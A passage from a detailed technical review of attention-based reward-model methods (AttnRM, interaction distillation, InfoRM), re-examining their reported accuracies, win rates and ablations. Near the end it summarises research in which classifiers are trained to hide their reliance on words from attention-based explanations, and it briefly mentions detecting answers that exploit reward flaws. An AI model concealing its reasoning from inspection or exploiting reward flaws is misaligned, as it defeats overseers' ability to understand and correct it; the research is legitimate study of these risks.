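The context's share of attention more than doubled, so the model did not raise all its scores equally. The increase appeared in every group of layers and came out of the two markers' share, while the response's share rose slightly. The new pattern persists on unfamiliar text, which is one requirement for attention training to help.

It is less clear whether the extra attention went to the relevant text, because the measurements group tokens by position. Attention to the last fifth of the context rose the most, from 3.5% to 10.8%, while attention to the second fifth rose only from 3.4% to 4.9%. Relevant text in HH-RLHF tends to be near the end, so the model may have learned to attend to the end of the context regardless of what the text there contains.

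AttnRM's rewards for the two edited dialogues moved in the intended direction. When the question about a plant-based diet became one about environmental impact, its reward for the old answer fell from 2.89 to 1.57, much more than the standard model's did. Its reward for the list of gaming laptops was 1.37 before the edit and 1.41 after it, whereas the standard model's rose sharply. But these are only two hand-made examples, and the arbitrary offsets affect them too.

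RPR, the dataset in which a new scenario should reverse the preference, would have been a better test, but Dou and colleagues report only the standard model's result on it. They also did not use AttnRM to repeat the experiment that cut the beginning of the context. We therefore do not know whether AttnRM corrects the neglect of context that motivated it.

### Accuracy on other datasets

For the main test of generalisation, Dou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on RMB, WebGPT and SHP. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to questions, and SHP contains preferences inferred from Reddit votes.

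AttnRM was compared with the standard model and two other methods, neither of which acts on attention. WARM fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single model. LSAM adjusts the training labels and the required gap between rewards according to the quality of the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | WebGPT | SHP | RMB helpfulness | RMB harmlessness | Average |
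|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.21 | 52.05 | 56.24 | 66.68 | 58.80 |
| WARM | 62.55 | 53.19 | 57.03 | 67.41 | 60.05 |
| LSAM | 60.79 | 52.94 | 57.41 | 67.92 | 59.77 |
| AttnRM | 62.59 | 53.97 | 58.08 | 68.31 | 60.74 |
| AttnRM + WARM | 62.82 | 54.17 | 58.20 | 68.42 | 60.90 |
| AttnRM + LSAM | 62.56 | 53.99 | 58.47 | 68.39 | 60.85 |

AttnRM beat the standard model on every test set, by 1.6 to 2.4 points. Its average gain was 1.94 points, compared with 1.25 for WARM, and on WebGPT the two were practically level. Using both methods together gained 2.11 points on average, less than the roughly 3.2 expected if they corrected separate faults. This suggests that part of AttnRM's benefit is a general stabilising effect that WARM's weight averaging also provides.

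Training data matters much more than either method. On Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard for RMB, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model of the same size and family but trained on different data, scored 78.1% on helpfulness pairs, 20 points above AttnRM, and 75.9% on harmlessness pairs, 8 points above.

Dou and colleagues report no error bars for these accuracies, but RMB's 10,067 helpfulness pairs and 7,064 harmlessness pairs allow a rough estimate. If the pairs were independent and each model had its own test sample, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.7 points on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness. AttnRM's gains over the standard model are 2.6 and 2.1 times those standard errors, and its gains over WARM are 1.5 and 1.1 times.

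The true uncertainty could be larger, because RMB has five to seven pairs per prompt, or smaller, because both models judged the same pairs. The paper does not give the counts needed for a paired test.

Retraining could plausibly erase AttnRM's 0.7-point lead over WARM, judging by the differences between seeds that Le and colleagues found. The four gains over the standard model appear to come from one trained model of each kind, so they do not count as four replications. Training a reward model took about six hours on two machines, so a few repeats would have been practical.

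Zang's results show how much the set-up matters. Zang, who works at the same university as most of the AttnRM team, also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HH-RLHF and tested it on RMB. The standard model scored 56.7% on helpfulness, nearly the same as in Dou and colleagues' paper, but 56.6% on harmlessness, ten points lower than in theirs. WARM's harmlessness score was also lower in Zang's tests, at 56.8% against 67.4%. Neither paper explains this gap, which is six times as large as AttnRM's gain on the harmlessness set. Comparisons within the AttnRM paper can still be fair if all its models share one set-up, but scores from the two papers are not comparable.

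### Policies trained on unfamiliar prompts

Dou and colleagues also used the reward models in RLHF to train policies on prompts from three datasets outside HH-RLHF, so the reward models had to score answers to unfamiliar prompts throughout training. GPT-4o then compared each policy's answers to 100 prompts per dataset with those of a policy trained with the standard reward model.

| Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate (%) | 95% interval |
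|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 44 | 35 | 21 | 67.7 | 56–79 |
| Oasst1 (helpfulness) | 27 | 56 | 17 | 61.4 | 47–76 |
| Alpaca Farm (general) | 31 | 49 | 20 | 60.8 | 47–74 |

The intervals are wide because the win rate counts only prompts with a winner. Oasst1 had 44 of these, so the standard error is √(0.614 × 0.386 / 44) = 7.3 points. Only the SafeRLHF result is significant on its own. Across all three datasets, the AttnRM policies had 102 wins and 58 losses, a win rate of 63.8% with an interval of 56% to 71%, so they beat the standard policies overall.

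AttnRM had similar win rates over the standard model on familiar tasks: 64% on harmlessness, 63% on helpfulness and 68% on summaries of Reddit posts. Dou and colleagues attribute the good summarisation result to the importance of context in that task. However, AttnRM won 47 summary comparisons against WARM and lost 42, too small a difference to show that either is better. Dou and colleagues did not compare the two methods' policies on unfamiliar prompts, although that comparison matters most for the claim about generalisation.

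Dou and colleagues describe the comparison as one of quality, usefulness and harmlessness. But under the printed instructions, the judge, GPT-4o, must assess potential harm and consider negative effects on the user and society, for summaries as well as dialogue. A win on a helpfulness prompt or a summary may therefore partly reflect a safer answer instead of a more useful one.

### What each component contributes

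Dou and colleagues removed parts of AttnRM one at a time to see which ones matter, and compared each resulting policy with the standard one. Each win rate below comes from 200 prompts. The unfamiliar prompts are those from SafeRLHF and Oasst1.

| Version | Win rate, HH-RLHF (%) | Win rate, unfamiliar (%) | 95% interval, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, marked by GPT-4o | 63.79 | 65.14 | 56–74 |
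| Full, marked by Llama 3.1 8B | 62.64 | 62.82 | 52–74 |
| No marking (all context tokens) | 57.53 | 62.79 | 53–73 |
| No disparity term | 56.12 | 61.95 | 53–71 |
| No strength term | 54.65 | 54.12 | 44–65 |

The strength term seems to matter most. Without it, the policy won 46 comparisons on unfamiliar prompts and lost 39, which is consistent with no benefit. But the 11-point drop from the full method has a standard error of about 7 points if the two sets of comparisons are independent.

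The evidence for marking relevant segments is much weaker. Removing the marking lowered the win rate on unfamiliar prompts by 2.35 points, with a standard error of 6.9. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 6,500 decided comparisons for each version, and the two versions had 109 and 86. With Llama as the marker, the win rate was almost the same as with no marking. The gap was larger on HH-RLHF prompts, at 5 to 6 points, but still well within the sampling error.

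The version without marking beat the standard policy on unfamiliar prompts by 54 wins to 32. Most of AttnRM's apparent benefit therefore does not require a language model to identify the relevant text, and raising the attention scores on the whole context may be enough.

Dou and colleagues also varied the two coefficients. The win rate on unfamiliar prompts was 58.2% with a strength coefficient of 0.01, 61.6% with 0.1, 65.1% with 0.5, 63.2% with 1 and 55.1% with 2. They suggest that too high a coefficient makes the reward model give too little weight to the quality of the response. The disparity coefficient mattered less. Win rates ranged from 61.4% to 65.1% for values from 0.01 to 1.

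The team takes these results as evidence that the method is stable, and the win rate stays above 50% throughout. But the pattern is partly noise. Removing the strength term gave a win rate of 54.1%, four points lower than setting its coefficient to 0.01, even though a coefficient that small should have almost no effect. The chosen coefficients had the highest win rate on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. If the team chose them using these same comparisons, the main result of 65.14% is somewhat too high.

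Pairwise accuracy would have been a more precise measure for the ablations. RMB has more than 17,000 pairs, and scoring them doesn't require policy training or a judge. The paper reports accuracy only for the full method, so we do not know which component raised it.

### Other explanations for the gains

AttnRM changed attention and improved accuracy, but the experiments do not establish that the change in attention caused the improvement. They lack a control model trained to attend to randomly chosen segments, with the same number of tokens and the same coefficients. If that model did as well as AttnRM, the benefit would come from attending more to the context in general or from constraining the network, not from the choice of segments. The version without marking comes closest to this control, but it still rewards attention to the relevant segments along with the rest.

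A second control would constrain the network without increasing attention to the context, for example by keeping its attention scores close to those of the starting network. WARM partly serves as such a control, since it achieved almost two thirds of AttnRM's average accuracy gain without an attention term. But it works by a different mechanism, and nobody matched the strength of the two methods.

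Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o both marked the relevant segments in training and judged the finished policies, so AttnRM may have taught the reward model to weigh the same parts of a prompt as the judge does. RMB's labels come from GPT-4 Turbo, a related model. Dou and colleagues reply that GPT-4o's judgements agree closely with people's. They also randomised the order of the answers and told the judge to ignore length. These measures reduce some biases, but the judge is still the same model that marked the segments.

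This overlap does not seem to be the whole explanation, because AttnRM also gained about 2 points on WebGPT and SHP, where the preferences come from people, and the policy trained without any marking still beat the standard one. The overlap could more easily explain the small advantage of GPT-4o's marks over Llama's on unfamiliar prompts. Using a different judge, or human raters, would show how much the overlap explains.

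### Stated limitations and the search for replications

Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, because of limited computing resources. They say their range of test sets partly compensates for this, and they plan to try larger models. But attention patterns differ between networks, so more test sets do not make up for using a single base model. All the accuracy results also depend on one training dataset, HH-RLHF. A dataset with important instructions at the beginning would show whether the method directs attention to text because of its relevance or its position.

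The other limitation the paper mentions is that two extra loss terms could make training unstable. In response, the paper cites its coefficient tests and ablations, which do show that training worked at a range of settings. But these tests don't vary the random seed, so they don't show how much the results would change if the same training were repeated.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of AttnRM. Zang does not test or cite it. Tang, Ji and colleagues made a similar diagnosis for long contexts, but they responded with a multi-stage training strategy instead of an attention term, so their results do not test AttnRM either. Some of the AttnRM team have since worked on *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a remedy that acts on the reward instead of on attention.

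## Interaction distillation: copying attention patterns from a second model

AttnRM rewards attention to selected text and leaves the rest of the attention pattern unconstrained. Interaction distillation constrains much more of the pattern by training the reward model to copy the attention maps of a second network, the teacher. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*. They posted the paper in August and withdrew it in September, saying they needed to "adjust the context". A revised version followed in January 2026 as *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*.

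The method targets two limits of ordinary reward models: the causal mask and the separate processing of the two responses.

### A teacher that reads both responses together

The default teacher is DeBERTa-large, an encoder. Encoders are transformers without a causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. Zang and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled according to whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The teacher then processes the prompt with the chosen response and the prompt with the rejected response as one input. The reward model learns from the teacher's attention maps and does not use its entailment predictions.

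Interaction distillation comes from text matching, where systems decide whether two texts are related. Encoding the texts separately is fast, because a search engine can compute its documents' representations in advance, but the encoders can't compare individual words across the two texts. In *VIRT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained separate encoders to produce queries and keys that would give the same attention between the texts as a model that reads them together. Their encoders beat earlier separate encoders on several matching datasets.

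### The four maps and the loss

Let c be the sequence with the chosen response and r the one with the rejected response. The reward model processes them separately as usual, and the method then combines the resulting queries Q and keys K into four simulated attention maps:

- A(c→c) = Attn(Q_c, K_c), within the chosen sequence
- A(r→r) = Attn(Q_r, K_r), within the rejected sequence
- A(c→r) = Attn(Q_c, K_r), from the chosen sequence to the rejected one
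- A(r→c) = Attn(Q_r, K_c), from the rejected sequence to the chosen one

In the third map, for example, each row shows how one token of the chosen sequence would distribute its attention over the rejected sequence if it could see it. If T is the teacher's version of each map and l is a sequence's length in tokens, the loss for one layer is:

L_ID = ¼ × [ ‖T(c→c) − A(c→c)‖ / l_c + ‖T(r→r) − A(r→r)‖ / l_r + ‖T(c→r) − A(c→r)‖ / l_c + ‖T(r→c) − A(r→c)‖ / l_r ]

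The double bars denote the square root of the summed squared differences. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus η × L_ID, where η is a weight. Zang and colleagues tried values of η from 0.2 to 10. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was highest at 0.8, and the policy's win rate was highest at 1. Results were stable between 0.4 and 1.

In tests that applied the loss to between 1 and 24 layers, counting from the top, using only the last layer worked best, and this is the default. Running the teacher adds about 5% to the time per training batch and 3% to memory use. The finished reward model uses no more resources to run than an ordinary one.

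### Most of the copied attention is never used

The finished model scores each response with the causal mask back in place and without the other response as input. Both maps between the sequences therefore disappear, and the attention that produces the reward differs from the simulated maps. Li and colleagues recognised this problem in text matching and added a final step in which the two encoded texts attend to each other. Interaction distillation has no such step. By contrast, the encoder models in *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) take both options as input for every judgement.

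Even within a sequence, the default setting trains mostly on attention that has no direct effect on the reward. In the last layer, only the last token's attention affects the reward, and it fills one row of the map. In the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, a prompt and response together average about 218 tokens. For two sequences of that length, the four maps have 190,096 entries, and the two rows that affect the reward have 436, or 0.2%.

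The loss can still change the reward indirectly. All tokens share the matrices that produce queries and keys, and the gradient also reaches the hidden states from the layers below. Matching the teacher may therefore change how the network represents words throughout, and so improve the reward somewhat. If so, higher accuracy would not show that the reward model had started to attend to the right parts of the prompt.

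### Maps that may not fit together

The loss subtracts one map from another, so the maps must be the same size, but Llama and DeBERTa split text into tokens differently. If a sequence has 200 Llama tokens and 210 DeBERTa tokens, one map is 200 × 200 and the other is 210 × 210, so the subtraction is undefined. VIRT's formulas avoid this problem because the teacher and student have the same number of tokens and layers.

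Zang and colleagues say they supervise only the last layer because the models have different numbers of layers. They do not discuss the tokenisers, or how to pair Llama's 32 attention heads per layer with DeBERTa-large's 16. They also tried BERT, an older encoder, as a teacher, but it accepts at most 512 tokens. Two average helpfulness sequences total about 436 tokens, so many pairs must exceed that limit. The code presumably resizes, averages or truncates something, but anyone trying to reproduce the method would have to guess what.

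The teacher's maps and the simulated maps may also differ in scale. Each teacher token's attention weights add up to one across both sequences, but if the simulated maps also use the softmax, each of their rows adds up to one within a single sequence. Suppose a teacher token gives weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to two tokens in its own sequence, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two in the other. The closest simulated row for the other sequence is 0.55 and 0.45, which reduces the teacher's two-to-one preference to about 1.2 to one. VIRT avoids this by applying the softmax again to the teacher's scores for the other text alone, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. The formulas for interaction distillation omit that step.

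### InfoRM, the strongest baseline

Zang and colleagues compared their method with the standard reward model and with several remedies for noisy preference data. The best of these on average was InfoRM, which limits how much information the reward model can pass to its final score. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, replaced the usual linear head with two parts. An encoder turns the network's output into a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in a compact code. A small network then predicts the reward from a random sample of that code. The loss is:

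loss = Bradley-Terry loss + β × (KL⁺ + KL⁻)

KL⁺ and KL⁻ measure how far the codes for the two responses are from a standard normal distribution. Each number in a code contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). A number with μ = 0 and s = 1 contributes zero, but it is pure noise and contains no information about the response. Moving its mean to 2 adds 2β to the loss, so encoding a feature this way lowers the total loss only if it reduces the preference loss by more than 2β. Training should therefore remove details that do not help to predict the labels, which leaves the model less to overfit.

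The penalty cannot separate shortcuts from real signs of quality, because both help to predict the labels. Miao and colleagues themselves describe spurious features, such as length, as correlated with the ranking. The penalty could even reduce the model's use of the prompt if few training pairs depend on it.

InfoRM nonetheless worked well in their simulations, where a larger reward model stood in for human judges. With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the larger model's score fell late in reinforcement learning while the smaller model's score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), found that answers exploiting flaws in the reward had codes far from those of the fine-tuned model's answers. The compact code can therefore also help detect such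 answers.

### Accuracy on RMB and RewardBench

To test generalisation, Zang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward models on HH-RLHF and evaluated them on RMB and the original RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Besides WARM and InfoRM, it includes adaptive margins, which vary the required gap in reward from pair to pair, and label flipping, which reverses suspect labels.

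| Test set | Standard | Adaptive margins | Label flipping | WARM | InfoRM | Interaction distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB harmlessness | 56.63 | 57.27 | 57.78 | 56.84 | 58.90 | 59.07 |
| RMB helpfulness | 56.71 | 55.13 | 56.38 | 57.58 | 56.02 | 57.11 |
| Chat | 90.03 | 91.24 | 92.45 | 91.02 | 91.45 | 92.23 |
| Chat-Hard | 49.99 | 50.92 | 51.21 | 52.98 | 53.12 | 54.56 |
| Safety | 74.21 | 74.43 | 75.99 | 77.42 | 79.12 | 78.34 |
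| Reasoning | 61.42 | 62.75 | 62.19 | 63.44 | 62.90 | 67.23 |
| Average | 64.83 | 65.29 | 66.00 | 66.83 | 66.92 | 68.08 |

Interaction distillation scored 3.25 points higher on average than the standard model, but it gained 5.81 points on Reasoning and only 0.40 on RMB helpfulness. Reasoning accounts for an even larger share of its lead over InfoRM, at over 60%. Without that category, the average lead would be about half a point.

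Reasoning is also the most informative category for generalisation, because its pairs come from mathematics and programming, far from the conversations in HH-RLHF. RewardBench has 1,431 such pairs, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2 points if the scores are treated as independent. The gain over the standard model is about three times that, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it, although another training run might give a smaller gain.

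It is unclear why the gain should be largest on the Reasoning pairs. SNLI's sentences are short descriptions of everyday scenes, so fine-tuning on them taught the teacher nothing about proofs or programs, and the distillation used only HH-RLHF text. Perhaps the teacher's patterns help the model link matching or conflicting terms in any subject, or perhaps the distillation loss preserves general abilities that ordinary reward training damages. Measuring the last token's attention on the Reasoning pairs, with and without distillation, would help separate these explanations.

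All these models are weak by the standards of public reward models. Their scores on the four RewardBench categories average 73.1% with distillation and 68.9% without, whereas the 7-billion-parameter reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on other data scored 92.0%. No one has yet shown that distillation helps a reward model that is already good.

### A missing point

The revised paper is inconsistent in several places. The text gives the method's average as 68.25%, not 68.08%. It also says the method leads on both parts of RMB, although WARM is ahead on helpfulness. The ablation table lists a change of −0.11 points for the BERT teacher's average RMB accuracy, but the accuracies beside it imply a rise of 0.40.

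All three discrepancies would disappear if the method's helpfulness accuracy were 58.11% instead of 57.11%. Its overall average would then be 68.26%, it would beat WARM on helpfulness, and the BERT teacher's change would be −0.11. The other seven printed changes in RMB accuracy would also match to within rounding. The team may have corrected the score without updating the rest of the paper, or mistyped it and then calculated the average from the wrong figure. The gain on RMB helpfulness is therefore either 0.40 or 1.40 points.

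WARM's average has a separate error. Its six scores average 66.55%, not 66.83%, which slightly understates the new method's lead.

The paper describes all its differences as significant at the 5% level under Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare paired results. That is doubtful for a gain of 0.40 points on RMB's helpfulness pairs, which is a net of about 40 more correct out of 10,067. Under McNemar's test, this gain would be significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on at most about 4% of the pairs. Separately trained reward models are likely to differ on more than that.

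### What the ablations support

Zang and colleagues changed the teacher and removed parts of the loss. The win rates below are for each resulting policy against one trained with the standard reward model, on HH-RLHF prompts. The last column averages the two RMB accuracies as printed in the paper.

| Version | Win rate, helpfulness (%) | Win rate, harmlessness (%) | RMB harmlessness | RMB helpfulness | RMB average |
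|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method (DeBERTa tuned on SNLI) | 60.66 | 65.63 | 59.07 | 57.11 | 58.09 |
| DeBERTa without SNLI | 54.14 | 61.33 | 56.24 | 56.83 | 56.54 |
| BERT tuned on SNLI | 60.74 | 65.23 | 58.20 | 58.77 | 58.49 |
| BERT without SNLI | 54.92 | 62.09 | 56.55 | 57.21 | 56.88 |
| No loss within sequences | 52.45 | 57.23 | 57.04 | 57.19 | 57.12 |
| No loss between sequences | 58.44 | 62.98 | 58.22 | 57.86 | 58.04 |

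Fine-tuning the teacher makes the clearest difference. For both DeBERTa and BERT, RMB accuracy is close to the standard model's average of 56.67% without fine-tuning and about 1.6 points higher with it. The increase is roughly three standard errors in each case. The untuned teachers are a control that AttnRM lacks, because they add a loss of the same form with a different target. Their poor results are evidence against the idea that any constraint on attention would produce the gain, but they do not rule it out, because an untuned teacher's maps might be harder to match and so constrain the network differently. Shuffling the tuned teacher's maps would be a stricter control.

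Removing the loss between sequences lowered RMB accuracy by only 0.05 points, or by 0.55 if the full method's helpfulness score was really 58.11%. One would expect a small drop if a reward model cannot use attention between responses when it scores them. The loss within sequences mattered more. Zang and colleagues conclude that attention to the prompt is more important than comparison between responses. But the maps within a sequence also cover attention within the response and from the prompt to the response, and the experiment did not test these kinds of attention separately.

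The tests of combined methods are harder to believe. On the RMB average, distillation alone gained 1.4 points over the standard model and WARM alone gained 0.5, but the two together gained 4.3. Adaptive margins alone lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, but combining them with distillation gained 4.0. By contrast, AttnRM and WARM together gained less than the sum of their separate gains. Interactions this large could be real, but the combined models may have had different training settings, or results may vary widely between runs. If they vary that much, most of the differences in the ablation table are too small to interpret.

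Zang and colleagues also compared values of η and numbers of layers on the same benchmarks as the ablations. If they used those results to choose the final settings, the method was partly tuned on RMB, and its RMB scores are slightly too high. The large gain on Reasoning would be less affected, since those comparisons used RMB and not RewardBench.

### Policies trained with the distilled reward model

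The team also trained policies with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their answers. The table gives the win rate, in per cent, of the policy trained with interaction distillation. The totals combine wins and losses from all three tasks, and their 95% intervals assume 100 prompts per task.

| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reddit summaries | All three | 95% interval |
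|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.66 | 65.63 | 62.03 | 62.7 | 56–69 |
| WARM | 58.00 | 59.49 | 54.55 | 57.1 | 51–64 |
| InfoRM | 56.82 | 57.58 | 52.70 | 55.4 | 48–63 |

Interaction distillation clearly beat the standard reward model, but its advantage over InfoRM could be due to chance. The published counts are averages over five rounds of 100 samples. If every round used new prompts, the confidence interval for the comparison with InfoRM would narrow to about 52–59%, and the advantage would be statistically significant. If the rounds reused the same prompts, the wider interval is more appropriate.

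These comparisons used test prompts from HH-RLHF and the Reddit summarisation dataset, which match the training tasks, so they give little evidence of how the reward model would guide a policy on unfamiliar prompts. Dou and colleagues did test this for AttnRM.

### The changed baseline and the comparison with AttnRM

The two papers' standard models differ by ten points on RMB harmlessness, but this gap appeared only when the interaction distillation paper was revised. In that paper's first version, the standard model's RMB scores nearly matched those in the AttnRM paper, so differences in laboratory practice cannot explain the gap.

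The helpfulness score barely changed, so the cause is unlikely to be something that affected all of RMB, such as moving from pairs to best-of-N lists. The team may have used a different subset of the harmlessness data or trained a new model that judged harm less well. The distilled model's 59.07% on harmlessness is 7.6 points below Dou and colleagues' plain reward model, so the revised paper's 2.44-point gain may partly reflect a weak starting point.

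It is safer to compare gains within each paper than raw scores across papers. Averaged over the two parts of RMB, AttnRM gained 1.7 points over its standard model, and interaction distillation gained 1.4, or 1.9 using the higher helpfulness score. Both papers also tested WARM, which AttnRM beat by 1.0 point on the same average and interaction distillation beat by 0.9, or 1.4 using the higher score. These differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to favour either method.

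The two methods also act on different parts of the network. AttnRM raises the last token's scores on the prompt in every layer, so it trains attention that can affect the reward, but to be selective it needs a language model to mark the relevant text. Interaction distillation doesn't need the preference data to be marked, but at its default setting it works through the last layer and mostly trains attention that never affects the reward. If both improve accuracy by similar amounts, greater attention to the prompt may not be the common cause.

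Four of the seven authors listed on the interaction distillation paper in 2025, including AttnRM's first author, Shihan Dou, also worked on AttnRM, so a direct comparison would have been easy to arrange. Yet neither paper tests the other's method, and the AttnRM paper does not include InfoRM among its baselines. Training all four reward models from the same starting network with several random seeds and testing them on RMB and RewardBench would show whether either attention method has a real advantage over InfoRM.

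## Evidence about attention and transfer from other tasks

Years before AttnRM and interaction distillation, researchers trained text classifiers to attend to the words people consider important and tested whether this helped on unfamiliar data. Most of these classifiers are encoders with little more than 100 million parameters, so the results only partly apply to reward models. But the experiments include controls that the reward model studies lack.

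### Human highlights in natural language inference

Natural language inference resembles reward modelling because the model has to judge one text in relation to another. If the premise describes a dog swimming and the hypothesis describes the same dog asleep in bed, the correct label is contradiction. Quirks in the training data often let a model guess the label from the hypothesis alone, which is similar to the response-only shortcut in reward modelling.

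Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tried to correct this by training BERT's attention. They used e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which crowd workers highlighted the words that justified each label and also wrote an explanation. The target d divides the attention equally among the relevant tokens and gives the others zero. The best version averaged two such targets, one from the highlights and one from the words in the written explanation. The loss is:

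loss = classification loss + (λ/H) × Σₕ Σᵢ (a(h, i) − d(i))²

Here a(h, i) is the weight that attention head h gives to token i, H is the number of supervised heads, and λ was 1 for BERT. The weights are for attention from the classification token, whose final hidden state determines the label, much as the last token's final hidden state determines the reward in a reward model. If the target for four tokens is 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 and a head's weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, that head adds 0.50 to the loss. The formula uses weights after the softmax, so raising every score equally does not lower the loss, unlike in AttnRM.

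Supervising three of the last layer's 12 heads worked best. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 25 random seeds.

| Test set | BERT | With trained attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard (hypothesis-only model fails) | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
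| HANS (simple syntactic rules fail) | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI (written to be difficult) | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The first four gains remain significant after correction for multiple tests, but the gain on HANS does not. Both models did worse on ANLI than random guessing among three labels, so that result provides little evidence about attention.

Stacey and colleagues also ran a control that is needed for AttnRM. They shuffled the target attention weights among the words of the premise, and separately among those of the hypothesis, so that each sentence kept its share of the attention but the wrong words received it. Accuracy fell below plain BERT's, to 89.50% on SNLI and about 71.4% on MNLI. The benefit therefore came from attending to particular words, and a general constraint on the network or more attention to the premise would not have been enough. In AttnRM, by contrast,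 removing the marking of relevant text made little measurable difference.

The training also affected the layer below the one it acted on, where the share of attention on the premise and the separator after it rose from 31% to about 55%. This rise fits the larger gain on SNLI-hard, where a model has to use the premise, although the separator may be an attention sink.

The gain was smaller for DeBERTa, a stronger network: trained attention raised its SNLI accuracy by 0.10 points, from 92.59% to 92.69%. Reward models start from far stronger networks than either of these, and few preference datasets have human highlights, let alone the 550,000 annotated examples used here.

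### Which choices mattered in ER-Test

Attention is only one way to measure which words a model relies on. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared three measures: attention in the last layer, the gradient of the output multiplied by the input, and a separate network trained to predict each token's importance. For each measure, they tried six formulas for calculating the gap between the model's importance scores and human highlights.

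They trained BigBird, an encoder for long texts, to classify the sentiment of short film reviews, and tested it on three other sets of reviews. They also trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI. The table shows the range of results across the six formulas, as accuracy for sentiment and F1 for MNLI, both in per cent.

| Source of importance scores | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
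| No added loss | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Attention | 91.4–92.2 | 93.9–94.8 | 94.8–96.7 | 48.6–51.3 |
| Gradient × input | 89.5–92.0 | 88.0–94.6 | 84.5–95.5 | 46.6–55.3 |
| Separate network | 85.1–90.2 | 82.3–93.4 | 74.7–94.5 | 40.9–47.0 |

Attention was the most dependable choice, averaging above the baseline in all 24 comparisons. Gradients did best on MNLI, but their results depended on the formula. A formula that only required highlighted words to rank above the others gave the best MNLI score and the worst gradient-based scores on all three sets of reviews. The separate network usually lowered scores, perhaps because Joshi and colleagues trained it to match the highlights without checking that its output reflected how the classifier decided.

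The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. Using Welch's t-test on three seeds, the paper reports significant gains on unfamiliar data and none in-distribution. Recalculating that test from the printed means and standard deviations gives no significant gain on any of the three sets of reviews, because the baseline varied widely (by 6.8 points on long film reviews). Some gradient-based gains on e-SNLI itself, of nearly 3 points, are significant. The 24 comparisons that favour attention are also not independent, because they share the same few baseline runs.

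Attention training had mixed results on contrast sets, the test most like a preference reversal. A contrast set contains examples edited so that the correct label changes, and a model is consistent if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. For film reviews, attention training raised consistency from 73.9% to between 78.5% and 81.8%. For language inference, the closer match to reward modelling, consistency was 16.8% without attention training and between 16.7% and 19.3% with it, a smaller gain than on MNLI.

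Less annotation work was sometimes enough. Marking sentiment words from a fixed list worked about as well on unfamiliar reviews as highlighting each example by hand. On long film reviews, models scored 96.5% when a well-chosen 5% of the training examples were highlighted and 95.5% when all of them were. But highlighting a random 50% gave 89.8%, the same as no highlights, and this erratic pattern suggests the results are very noisy. On synthetic tests of specific skills, such as handling negation or typing errors, highlights helped only when every training example had them.

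### Attention can change without the decision changing

The dispute over attention as explanation left open whether training could separate a model's attention from its reasoning. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that it can. They chose words that a model needed for its task and added a penalty for attending to them:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

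With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 when those words receive 90% of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%.

In one task, BERT classified the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the penalty on attention applied to the whole review. The largest share of attention that any head gave the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. Without the review, accuracy was 50.4%, so the penalised model must still have been using it.

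Experiments on simpler networks showed how this happens. When Pruthi and colleagues set a recurrent network's attention on gendered pronouns to zero, the network still identified the gender of a biography's subject over 99% of the time. Recurrent networks pass information from word to word, so this one had copied information from the pronouns into neighbouring words before the attention layer. A network that couldn't pass information between words produced larger vectors for the words whose attention was penalised, which offset their tiny weights. Both can happen in a transformer reward model, because its response tokens can take up information from the prompt and its value vectors can vary in length.

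These models learned to hide their use of certain words. AttnRM instead raises attention, so the risk is that a model attends to the prompt without using it. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this directly. They trained a sentiment classifier's top-layer attention to match human highlights, then measured each word's importance by methods the training had not targeted.

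The table shows how well each method picked out the highlighted words on in-distribution data, where 50 is chance. The last column is for a stricter version, which required attention combined across all layers to match the highlights closely. The bottom row is the average F1 over four unfamiliar sets of reviews. All figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Top-layer attention trained | Strict, all layers |
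|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention combined across layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
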